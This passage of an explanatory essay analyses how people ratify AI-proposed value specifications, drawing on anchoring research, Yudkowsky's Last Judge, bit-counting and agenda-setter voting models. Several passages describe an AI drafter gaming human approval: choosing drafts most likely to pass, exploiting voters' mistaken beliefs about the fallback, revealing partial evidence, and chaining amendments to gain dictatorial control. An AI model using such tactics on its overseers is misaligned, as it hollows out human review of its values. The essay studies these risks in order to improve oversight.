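# Anchoring and default effects when people ratify values proposed by an AI

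## How people are asked to approve values an AI has worked out

In plans for aligning artificial intelligence with human values, ratification means that people approve or refuse a value specification they did not write. A value specification is a written or formal account of the principles, priorities, weights and thresholds an AI system is to act on. Under some of these plans, the AI works out the specification from what people have told it or from a model of what they would want, and people then vote on the finished text. That text is the proposal, and the voters are the ratifiers.

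Documents roughly like this, called constitutions, are already in use. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) describe an AI constitution as a text that defines what a system should prioritise, avoid and balance. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns first from answers revised to fit the text, and then from feedback based on the text instead of human ratings. Changing the wording can therefore change what the model does. Developers have mostly written these texts themselves, though OpenAI sought public input on its models' rules in 2025.

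### What a value specification contains

A very short specification, invented for illustration, might have five clauses:

1. Principle: do not deceive the people you serve.
2. Principle: leave people free to make their own choices about their own lives.
3. Priority order: where clauses 1 and 2 conflict, follow clause 1.
4. Weight: count a harm to someone living fifty years from now as 0.7 of the same harm today.
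5. Threshold: stop and ask a human before any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone.

Most people would probably accept the two principles immediately. The priority order takes more thought, because a patient's request for comforting falsehoods about an illness is a choice that clause 2 protects but clause 1 overrides. Few people already have a view on whether the weight or the threshold should be 0.7 rather than 0.5, even though that number could determine whether the AI recommends building a sea wall.

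The practical reason for having an AI draft values is that millions of people may have a stake in them when a system is widely used, and their views repeat, overlap and contradict one another. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for condensing such material. The researchers started with survey answers about how AI should behave and the reasons people gave for preferring one AI response to another. A language model rewrote these as separate principles. Software grouped principles of similar meaning, the language model summarised the most central ones in each group, and a scoring rule picked the ten that made up the final constitution. The scoring rule works on principles that no stakeholder has seen, so a high score doesn't show that people support them. Bell and colleagues say the result is only a candidate, which people should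 discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on it, but they offer no method for doing so.

### Extrapolated volition and the Last Judge

An older and more ambitious reason for letting an AI work out the values is that people may be bad at saying what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than its makers, and began by rejecting short lists of moral rules. Yudkowsky argued that human psychology has hundreds of drives. If everything people care about is a sum of components, say U1 + U2 + ... + U245, then ten commandments would at best transfer rough copies of the first ten, and a powerful AI would disregard the rest entirely. It might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. The five clauses above are incomplete in the same way. They don't mention privacy or animals, and a ratifier who finds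 each clause reasonable could easily miss the omissions.

Yudkowsky's alternative was to have the AI extrapolate what people would want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts, which here is box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect that your friend would want it. The page names three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better understanding and control of oneself.

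In the full proposal, the AI does this for all of humanity and acts where the extrapolated wishes agree. It considers how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. Where wishes diverge, the AI leaves the options open.

Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by distance. A person would readily agree with a short-distance result once someone explained it. They would need long education and argument before agreeing with a medium-distance result, and they could not currently understand a long-distance one. An ordinary ratification vote can therefore test a short extrapolation fairly well, but a long one hardly at all.

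Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acted on it and return "one bit of information, 1 or 0". The Judge could only let the AI proceed or stop it. Yudkowsky held that neither looking at the outcome nor declining to look was a trivial step.

The argument against letting a Last Judge see the future before approving it is that morals change. Many Americans of 1800 would recoil if shown America in 2000, and Yudkowsky thought even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A good future would shock its judges too, so a judge's horror is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, and a veto gives the past control over the future. The argument for looking is a safety rule that people should trust no part of the system until they have seen that it works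 better than they do. Yudkowsky left it to later theory to settle whether a Last Judge was necessary. But when a correspondent worried that an extrapolated majority might approve something terrible, he relied on the Judge in his answer, since the Judge would have to approve it first.

He was stricter about what a judge may do. A judge may stop the process but not adjust the result, because anyone who can adjust it until it suits them has taken over the decision. He thought programmers might try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants, but that trying sixteen would be a sign of incompetence.

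Arbital restates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build such a machine, peek at its plans and find no glorious deaths in battle. If they look, they would be tempted to override a result better than their own values, but if they don't, a technical mistake could go unnoticed and destroy them. The page suggests having a single human answer 1 or 0 and pass no other information to the programmers. It also sketches an up-or-down vote among the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. After a first refusal, the AI would try again without those extrapolated people who would use unchecked power with no care for others. After a second, it would shut down. The fallback, meaning what happens after a refusal, strongly affects how freely ratifiers can say no.

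The Last Judge looks at an outcome, whereas someone ratifying a value specification reads clauses and has to imagine the outcomes. *Superintelligence 25*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises a difficulty that applies to both. Bostrom suggested that a separate AI could describe in advance what the main system would do. The notes describe this as a valuable guard against catastrophe, but give a reason to doubt that it would work. If human values are too nuanced for the AI to have learned them all, it is unlikely to know which parts of the future to point out as objectionable.

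### Four influences on the answer

Psychologists and economists have described several ways in which the manner of asking changes the reply. Four of them bear directly on ratification.

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman named and demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The 0.7 in clause 4 could affect a ratifier in the same way, but an AI's figure is presumably not random, so moving towards it may be sensible.

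A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. People may keep it because they like it, because they take it for a recommendation, or because they put off deciding, and the record of their choices looks the same in each case.

Status quo bias is a preference for the existing state of affairs beyond what its merits explain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested it by giving different students different wordings of the same decision. In one problem, the student has inherited money and chooses among four investments. In the neutral wording all four are new, while in the other a large part of the inheritance is already in one of them. Extrapolating from their results, they calculated that if two options were equally popular in a neutral choice, making one the status quo would raise its share from 50% to 59%. With four equally popular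 options, its share would rise from 25% to 38.5%. The bias was weaker where people had strong preferences. If these findings about investments and budgets carry over to values, they suggest that a person ratifying an AI's proposals is less prone to the bias on honesty than on a discount for future harms. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with two preregistered experiments on 311 and 316 Americans, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

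Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes to a question whatever its content. The standard check is to ask two similar groups opposite versions of a question. For example, one group is asked whether honesty should come before personal choice, and the other whether personal choice should come before honesty. If most people in both groups agree, much of the agreement comes from the form of the question.

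### Four forms of ratification

The simplest form is an explicit yes or no on the whole proposal, as in a referendum on a constitution. It invites acquiescence, and because the clauses are bundled, a ratifier who objects only to the weight in clause 4 must either accept it or reject the other four clauses too. Status quo bias can favour approval if the AI already runs on the proposed values, or refusal if refusing keeps present arrangements in place. Anchoring is less visible because nobody has to name a figure, although the draft may still shape a ratifier's idea of what a reasonable specification looks like.

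Voting on each clause separately removes the bundling. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a committee of 50 that admitted a provision when at least half its members voted for it. The researchers also propose giving committees options beyond yes and no, such as marking a provision as contested and printing a minority wording beside the main one, or deliberately leaving it underdetermined. A committee voting this way can quickly run short of attention. The simulated committee could handle 20 items a round, and even with no hostile participants, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds. The simulation cannot show whether clause votes resist bias, because it assumes that honest members judge each proposal correctly 85% of the time, with no lean towards yes.

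When Bell and colleagues tested two rival constitutions on real people, a clear preference appeared only when people read them side by side. One constitution came from the researchers' own procedure and the other from an earlier method, and each had ten principles. Of the 51 people who read both drafts together, 41 preferred the new one. Another 50 people rated principles from both drafts one at a time, without being told to compare the drafts. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 4.44 for principles from the new draft and 4.57 for those from the earlier draft, a difference that was not statistically significant. A clause-by-clause vote might well have passed either text. The high ratings could reflect acquiescence, or it could be that nearly everything in both drafts was unobjectionable and the problem with the earlier draft was what it left out.

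A third form is to give people a pre-filled draft and let them edit it. This seems more generous than a vote because ratifiers can add what is missing, but it is also the form most exposed to anchoring and default effects. Someone who thinks a figure of 0.7 is too high will adjust from 0.7, and any clause that nobody touches stays in. The order of events may make a difference. In a comment on *Human-AI complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain, Greig and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Sophie Bridgers sketched a procedure in which selected people first answer and debate a series of questions. The AI turns their answers into a proposed constitution, they criticise it, and the AI revises it or challenges criticisms that contradict what they said earlier. The ratifiers therefore record their views before they see a draft, though an AI that argues back also influences them. Another commenter objected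 that an AI good enough at prediction could forecast the committee's verdict and make the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the forecast was right.

Finally, an organisation can publish the proposal, set a date and count silence as assent. Approval is then the default. Acquiescence plays little part because nobody has to answer, and anchoring plays little part for people who never open the document. The count of assenting people includes everyone who agreed, everyone who did not care and everyone who did not know they could refuse. Beltoft and colleagues describe the worst version of this with a phrase from the literature on citizen participation: participation staged to legitimate decisions already made.

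A high approval rate could result from any of these influences or from plain agreement. Suppose 85% of ratifiers accept the five clauses with a weight of 0.7. If 85% of the same people would have accepted 0.3, then whoever or whatever drafted clause 4 chose the weight, not the voters. The second figure is the proposal's counterfactual acceptance, the rate at which the same people would have accepted a materially different proposal. An ordinary ratification never measures this rate.

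The other missing comparison is with a case in which nobody was asked. A 2023 experiment comes close to providing it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, without giving them a finished draft to approve. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the one Anthropic had written itself, so asking people changed the content. Studies of ratification need to show how the final values would have differed if the proposal had been different, or if people had never been asked.

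## The view that approval adds little to the proposal

Sceptics of ratification expect the final values to depend heavily on what the AI proposed and hardly at all on the vote. Their premises come mostly from critics of human oversight, who have studied how people check the output of automated systems, so applying those premises to value specifications is an inference.

### How a flawed proposal could pass

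The argument starts with the AI's power to choose what people vote on. A specification with thirty clauses could take an enormous number of forms, and the AI picks one. Good intentions don't remove this power. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers who ground an AI in the wishes of all humanity still choose the first definition of those wishes. Different first definitions might lead to different final values, each the best by its own standard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar point about far simpler systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). By the time a person sees a recommendation, the system has already determined which data are relevant and what to infer from them.

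Ratifiers then see only the chosen text. Someone reading clause 4 of the invented specification, which gives future harms a weight of 0.7, does not see a rival draft that gives them 0.5. In the study by Bell and colleagues, people showed a clear preference between two constitutions only when they saw both together. Without a rival draft to compare, people judge any change against the one they were given, and research on anchoring and defaults suggests that many will stay close to it.

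Refusing also takes more effort than accepting, because a person who refuses has to find a fault and be ready to defend the objection. EDPS describes operators who don't override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Longer documents make this worse, and an AI can write clauses much faster than any public can read them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical model of the human effort that AI-assisted work requires, puts the effort of checking at no less than a fixed fraction of the output's size. The fraction shrinks as people come to trust the AI, but the experience they need to learn how far to trust it also grows with the size of the job. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), review becomes nominal when material keeps arriving faster than reviewers can handle it, those who submit it can add more with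 little effort, and the reviewers or their organisations are held responsible for the errors.

The AI may also be able to predict what people will approve. Suppose ratifiers would reject 70% of flawed drafts picked at random. An AI that writes a hundred flawed drafts and submits the one most likely to pass will nearly always submit one they would approve. Choosing drafts by expected approval is enough to produce this result, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If all these steps hold, most proposals will pass regardless of their content.

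### The counting argument

We can measure the drafter's advantage in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose each of thirty clauses has four plausible variants, as clause 4 might have 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Picking one of four variants takes two bits, so choosing a whole specification from the 4^30 possible ones (more than a billion billion) takes 60. A vote on the finished text has two outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit and the drafter supplies at least 59. The same limit applies to Yudkowsky's Last Judge, who can only approve or veto.

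A yes-or-no vote supplies a full bit of information only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If 91% of proposals pass, the result carries at most 0.44 bits, since an observer could usually have guessed it. Sixty yes-or-no questions could identify any one of 2^60 possible specifications if each question halved the remaining candidates, but refusing a proposed text rules out only that text, and the drafter then picks the next one.

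Adding voters adds little information. A million ballots can produce a million and one different tallies, which is almost 20 bits, but a pass-or-fail rule reduces this to at most one bit. Voting on the thirty clauses separately raises the maximum to 30 bits, half of what the drafting took.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) gives a more general version, in which human feedback is a channel of limited capacity. People compress their values into judgements, then express those judgements as observable signals. The paper derives a lower bound on the resulting system's error that depends on the channel's capacity and does not fall with more data. Approval of a complete specification would be an extremely narrow channel of this kind.

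### How much a yes reveals about quality

The counting argument concerns who chose the content, not whether the content is good. One bit could in principle settle the second question. A proposal is faithful here if the ratifiers would still endorse it once they fully understood it and its consequences, and flawed if they would not. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Take 1,000 proposals, of which 600 are faithful. Ratifiers accept 95% of the faithful ones and 85% of the flawed ones, so 570 faithful and 340 flawed proposals pass. Of the 910 that pass, 570 are faithful, or about 63%. An observer who was 60% confident in a proposal before the vote (the prior probability) should therefore be about 63% confident after a yes (the posterior probability). Bayes' rule states the same calculation in general form:

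P(faithful | yes) = P(yes | faithful) × P(faithful) / P(yes) = 0.95 × 0.60 / 0.91 ≈ 0.63

The vertical bar means "given". If the ratifiers instead accept only 30% of flawed proposals, 570 faithful and 120 flawed ones pass, and a yes raises confidence from 60% to about 83%.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, the acceptance rate for faithful proposals divided by the rate for flawed ones. It is about 1.12 for the lenient ratifiers and 3.17 for the discerning ones. Before the vote, the odds that a proposal is faithful are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds after a yes, about 1.7 for the lenient ratifiers and 4.75 for the discerning ones. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

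Mutual information measures how much the result of the vote, averaged over yes and no, reduces uncertainty about whether the proposal is faithful. Before the vote, that uncertainty is 0.97 bits, just under one because a 60–40 split is easier to guess than an even one. The lenient ratifiers' vote reduces it by about 0.02 bits, to 0.95, and the discerning ratifiers' vote reduces it by about 0.37.

These figures treat the ratifiers as a single judge. A majority vote among many people amplifies any tendency they have. If each person independently accepts flawed proposals 85% of the time, a large electorate passes all of them along with all the faithful ones, so passing doesn't distinguish the two. If the rate is 30%, the electorate rejects every flawed proposal. At 85%, the size of the majority would still be informative, and a rule requiring 90% support would separate proposals that attract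 95% from those that attract 85%. But whoever set that threshold would have to know the 85% rate. Real voters are also not independent, since they all read the same draft.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself

The table adds two more invented cases to the ones above.

| Ratifiers | Faithful before the vote | Accept if faithful | Accept if flawed | Proposals that pass | Faithful after a yes | Information in the vote |
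|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 95% | 85% | 91% | 63% | 0.02 bits |
| Discerning | 60% | 95% | 30% | 69% | 83% | 0.37 bits |
| Discerning, with a good drafter | 95% | 95% | 15% | 91% | 99% | 0.13 bits |
| Strict but undiscerning | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0 bits |

Two of these groups approve 91% of what they see. One approves most proposals with little checking, while the other checks carefully and finds little to reject. An outsider who knows only the approval rate cannot tell them apart. Frequent refusal doesn't show that people are checking well either, since the strict group rejects most proposals regardless of quality. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that declaring that AI systems are supervised doesn't prove that they are, and that a high rate of corrections doesn't necessarily mean the oversight is good. It recommends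 looking at the reasons for rejections and at individual cases as well as the rates.

The missing figure is how often the same people would have accepted an alternative (counterfactual acceptance). When the alternative is flawed, this is the 85% or 30% in the calculation. A high rate is less of a problem when the alternative is also acceptable. Someone who would have approved either 0.7 or 0.5 in clause 4 may sincerely think both are reasonable, in which case their approval shows only that the number is within the range they find tolerable.

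Measuring how often people approve flawed proposals requires showing them something other than the real proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests a similar test for companies where AI agents do much of the work. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and measure the share that both AI monitors and human staff miss. The equivalent for a value specification would be a draft with a clause that ratifiers ought to refuse. But randomly planted flaws could overstate how well ratifiers catch flaws in the AI's own drafts if those drafts were selected for being likely to win approval.

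*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains that signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before deciding. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Defaults and the effort of refusing could make people readier to accept a proposal without making them any worse at spotting flaws. In the standard version of the model, if the discerning ratifiers' criterion shifts by one standard deviation towards yes, they accept 99.6% of faithful proposals and 68% of flawed ones. Their approval then raises confidence that a proposal is faithful from 60% to only 69%, although their sensitivity has not changed.

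Some proposals would be hard to judge even for someone with high sensitivity and no lean towards yes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that follows the extrapolated wishes of infants and produces a future full of bereaved parents. A Last Judge sees this future, reads wise-sounding moral philosophy defending it, and has to decide whether it is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect such an outcome, but admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

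### What people accept when the AI is wrong

The closest measurements come from tasks with checkable answers, and one set closely resembles the lenient case. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks approval may have become automatic, but also that most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the 97% could reflect either. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

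If users approve safe commands about 97% of the time and dangerous ones about 86%, the likelihood ratio is roughly 1.12, the same as for the lenient ratifiers. This comparison is rough because it combines everyday users with testers. Anthropic also published its figures to explain why it was making automatic review the default. And a person ratifying a specification is not answering dozens of prompts a day. The same users reject 39% of the longer plans Claude Code proposes, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully. They may well, but the 39% doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the bad ones, and an approval rate has the same defect.

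*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides both of the rates that the calculation needs. It covers more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people across ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of all disagreements, so it was right in about 73% of those where people adopted its advice. On average, the decision to adopt or refuse carries about 0.02 bits of information about whether the AI was right, as little as the lenient ratifiers' decisions carry, even though these people refused most of the advice. The small gap between the two acceptance rates limits what decisions can reveal, both for these people, who were too stubborn, and for the people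 testing Claude Code, who were too compliant. Berger and colleagues' subjects had formed their own view before they took or refused the advice, which someone asked to approve a complete draft may never have done.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found a similar mixture in public life. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Seven of the policies required "meaningful" involvement without defining it.

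EDPS adds the case of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used an algorithm to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. EDPS cites this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and mentions another scholar's term for such arrangements, "quasi-automation". The case is weak evidence on its own, since officers ought to follow a tool that is usually right. EDPS also describes a study of 27 radiologists that bears more directly on flawed proposals. When an AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

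Green also argues that a human signature can make a faulty system look legitimate and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the person who signed. *Flow-by-Flow* cites the scholar Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs responsibility without having meaningful control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to provide control when reviewers lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority to exercise it. Ratifying a value specification could have the same effect on a much larger scale. If 91% approval is almost no evidence of quality, but officials and the public treat it as a mandate, the vote makes a flawed specification harder to challenge.

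### The objection that bits do not measure importance

An obvious weakness of the counting argument is that a small amount of information can make a large difference. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits and may protect someone's life savings. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a paper on training language models with random rewards, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask how much information a researcher adds by picking the best of several finished training runs. Choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log2 N bits, so choosing among eight conveys at most three. But they note that this does not limit the improvement, since "one bit can choose between a perfect and a poor candidate".

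*Information Systems in Management Science*, an article about the economics of business information, defines the value of information as the difference it makes to the outcome, and discusses an example showing that this value need not follow directly from the amount of uncertainty removed. By that standard, the 59 bits that the drafter supplies could have little value. If nearly all of the 2^60 specifications were good and a few were catastrophic, a ratifier who reliably stopped the catastrophic ones would supply far less than one bit but all of the value.

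The 60 bits may also overstate how much remains undecided. *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents a model in which people need to provide only the part of their intention that the AI cannot already infer. An AI that knows humans well might settle 50 of the 60 bits correctly without asking, which would leave 1,024 candidates. Sceptics can answer that the remaining ten bits are likely to concern unfamiliar questions, such as how much to discount future harms, where the AI has the least evidence and ratifiers are least likely to notice a bad answer.

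The counting argument shows that the drafter selects nearly all of the content, but it can't show that the vote is worthless. That depends on the acceptance rates. A yes-or-no vote can separate a perfect specification from a poor one only if people accept the first and reject the second, and the lenient ratifiers usually accept both. They still reject 15% of flawed proposals. The value of those rejections depends on how bad the proposals are and what happens after a refusal.

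## The view that the power to refuse is a real check

Defenders of ratification can accept that most proposals will pass and that a yes vote is weak evidence of quality. They argue that people sometimes refuse a bad proposal, which may prevent a very large loss, and that a drafter who expects a vote may write something more acceptable.

### What a rarely used veto is worth

The value of refusals depends on how often proposals are flawed, how often ratifiers refuse the flawed ones, and how much loss each of those refusals prevents. Against this stands the cost of refusing good proposals by mistake:

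value = P(flawed) × P(refuse | flawed) × loss avoided − P(faithful) × P(refuse | faithful) × cost of a mistaken refusal

The lenient ratifiers in the earlier calculation refused 15% of flawed proposals and 5% of faithful ones, and 40% of the proposals they saw were flawed. Suppose that, compared with the fallback, adopting a flawed specification leaves people 100 units worse off and adopting a faithful one leaves them 10 units better off (these figures are invented, like the rates). Correct refusals then save an average of 0.40 × 0.15 × 100 = 6 units per proposal, and mistaken ones lose 0.60 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3. The veto's net benefit is 5.7 units per proposal, even though the vote carries only 0.02 bits of information about quality. With discerning ratifiers, who refuse 70% of flawed proposals, the net benefit would be 27.7 units.

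The figure of 5.7 is the veto's gain over adopting every proposal without asking anyone. Adopting every proposal would leave people 34 units worse off on average than keeping the fallback, and with the lenient ratifiers' veto they are still 28.3 units worse off. The veto therefore helps, but people would do better to keep the fallback than to adopt the proposals these ratifiers approve. At these stakes, people should adopt a proposal only if the chance that it is flawed is below one in eleven, and after a yes from the lenient ratifiers that chance is still 37%.

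A veto can do harm when the fallback is terrible. If refusing a faithful proposal loses 100 and adopting a flawed one loses only 10, a veto held by the same ratifiers is worth −2.4.

The formula also treats the share of flawed proposals as fixed, although a drafter may respond to the prospect of a vote by proposing fewer of them. If it cut that share from 40% to 20%, people would be 22 units better off on average before anyone refused a proposal. How much a drafter changes its proposals depends on its goals and on what voters will accept.

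### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, the agenda setter, that alone can put a spending plan to the voters. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what voters will accept. Voters can only accept or reject the plan, and if they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the community.

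In a simple case, one ratifier votes on one clause. Suppose the clause sets how much an AI may do without asking a human, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). The ratifier's ideal is 5, and they consider settings equally far above and below that equally bad. The drafter wants 9. If a refusal leaves the setting at 2, the ratifier will accept any proposal from 2 to 8, because each is at least as close to 5 as 2 is (assuming a tie counts as a yes). The drafter therefore proposes 8, and the ratifier accepts.

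| Fallback | Ratifier accepts | Final setting | Distance from the ratifier's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 2 |

Without a vote, the drafter would impose 9, four steps from what the ratifier wants. If the ratifier can refuse and the fallback is 4, the drafter has to come down to 6. If the fallback is 0, the drafter still gets 9. The veto guarantees only that the ratifier ends up no worse off than under the fallback. With a fallback of 2 or 4, the ratifier ends up no better off either, because the drafter takes the whole gain from agreement.

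Ratifiers in this model approve every proposal, whether the veto has moved the setting by three steps or not at all. A high approval rate therefore can't show that a vote did nothing or that the proposals were good.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must knock down an old bridge to replace it. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get through a vote. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a replacement so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Under ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the right size of the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one.

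How well the power to refuse protects a ratifier also depends on what the drafter knows. Suppose the fallback is 2 and the drafter thinks the ratifier's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 5. A ratifier with an ideal of 4 would refuse anything above 6, and one with an ideal of 5 would refuse anything above 8. If the drafter proposes 8, the ratifier would refuse half the time, leaving the outcome at 2, so proposing 6 is better for the drafter on average. A ratifier with an ideal of 5 then gets 6 instead of 8 because the drafter was unsure. Ratifiers lose this protection when an AI drafter can predict each one's limit.

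A drafter may also control what ratifiers know. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who chooses what evidence to produce before the vote. When the proposer expects its aims to differ enough from the vetoer's, it does best by revealing partial information, and a test with only two possible results is enough. This gives the proposer more power than control of the agenda alone. An AI that drafts a specification and also explains its effects would have both kinds of power.

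### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal saw a natural test of the model in Oregon, where state law let each school district raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount grew by 6% a year from a base dating back to the district's 1916 spending, so the fallback reflected past budgets rather than what current residents wanted. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools. Any larger budget needed voters' approval, and in some districts failed votes closed the schools for months.

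Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that closure became a threat when voters believed the fallback was below about $211 per student. Proposed spending was 14.3% higher in districts just below this threshold than in districts just above it, as the model predicts. Voters seemed almost entirely unaware of state grants, which averaged $229 per student and would still have arrived after a refusal. They therefore overestimated the damage a refusal would do, which allowed setters to propose higher spending. An AI that describes the consequences of refusing its own proposal could benefit from the same kind of mistake without changing the fallback.

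Oregon later changed the fallback so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters refused a budget kept at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. A change in the rules is better evidence than a comparison of districts, which may differ in other ways.

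Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts and found that setters in large districts acted more like the budget-maximisers of the model, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. Romer and Rosenthal took part in all of these tests of their own model. A school budget is also a single number that the setter plausibly wants to increase, whereas a value specification has many clauses, and perhaps nobody knows which way its drafter leans.

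### What happens when people refuse an AI's proposal

In Yudkowsky's plan, a refusal by the Last Judge stops the AI from acting at all. If few people depend on the system, stopping it does little harm and the Judge can be strict. If hospitals and power grids already run on it, a refusal would do serious harm, more like closing the schools, and the model predicts that people will accept almost anything.

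A gentler rule would keep the existing specification in force until people approve a new one, much as Oregon's safety net kept the previous year's budget. Developers already train models on constitutions, so a fallback exists. The protection depends on the quality of the old text, though, and a text written for a chatbot may be no use for a much more powerful system.

Refusal may also lead to outcomes that no rule mentions. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes sensible developers whose judge keeps refusing. They conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the off switch is faulty. They also fear that if they stop, the result will be a far worse AI that a rival team is about to launch, so they disable the switch and go ahead.

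A refusal will often just lead to another draft, and repeated submissions can weaken a veto. If discerning ratifiers refuse each flawed proposal 70% of the time, and each refusal is independent of the last, they have a 34% chance of refusing three in a row. For the lenient ratifiers, the chance is 0.3%. With no limit on attempts, a flawed proposal would eventually pass, so the veto would only delay it.

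Oregon's school districts could vote several times on the same year's budget. Of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Refusal barely changed what setters asked for. Among the 42 districts where the first vote failed, 16 resubmitted the same figure, three asked for more, and only ten cut the proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more parents who feared school closure turned out for later votes, and that some opponents changed their minds as closure approached. They also cite a Michigan district that refused a budget and then passed an identical one on a higher turnout.

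In theory, repeated offers could help the ratifier. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) examines a proposer who doesn't know the vetoer's preferences and can keep making offers. The vetoer has a reason to refuse even an offer that beats the fallback, because refusal may bring a better one. In the example above, a ratifier offered 8 might hold out for 6. A proposer that can commit to making no further offers removes this option, and *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) identifies that commitment as a key assumption behind its results. But the sequential model also has equilibria in which a patient proposer does as well as one that can commit. Holding out is even harder for a large public, since no single voter can threaten to refuse on its behalf.

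Repeated proposals are most dangerous when a majority decides and each approved proposal becomes the next fallback. Suppose three voters have 30 units each, and each votes for any change that leaves them better off than they are now. The drafter first proposes 31, 31 and 0, keeping the other 28 for itself. It then proposes 32, 0 and 1, and finally 0, 1 and 2. Every vote passes by two to one, and the drafter ends up with 87 of the 90 units. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves more generally that a drafter who can fit each proposal to the current default has dictatorial power, under a condition that it describes as widely satisfied. Keeping the old specification as the fallback would protect a single ratifier, but not a shifting majority facing an AI that proposes one amendment after another.

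### Constitutional referendums from 1789 to 2016

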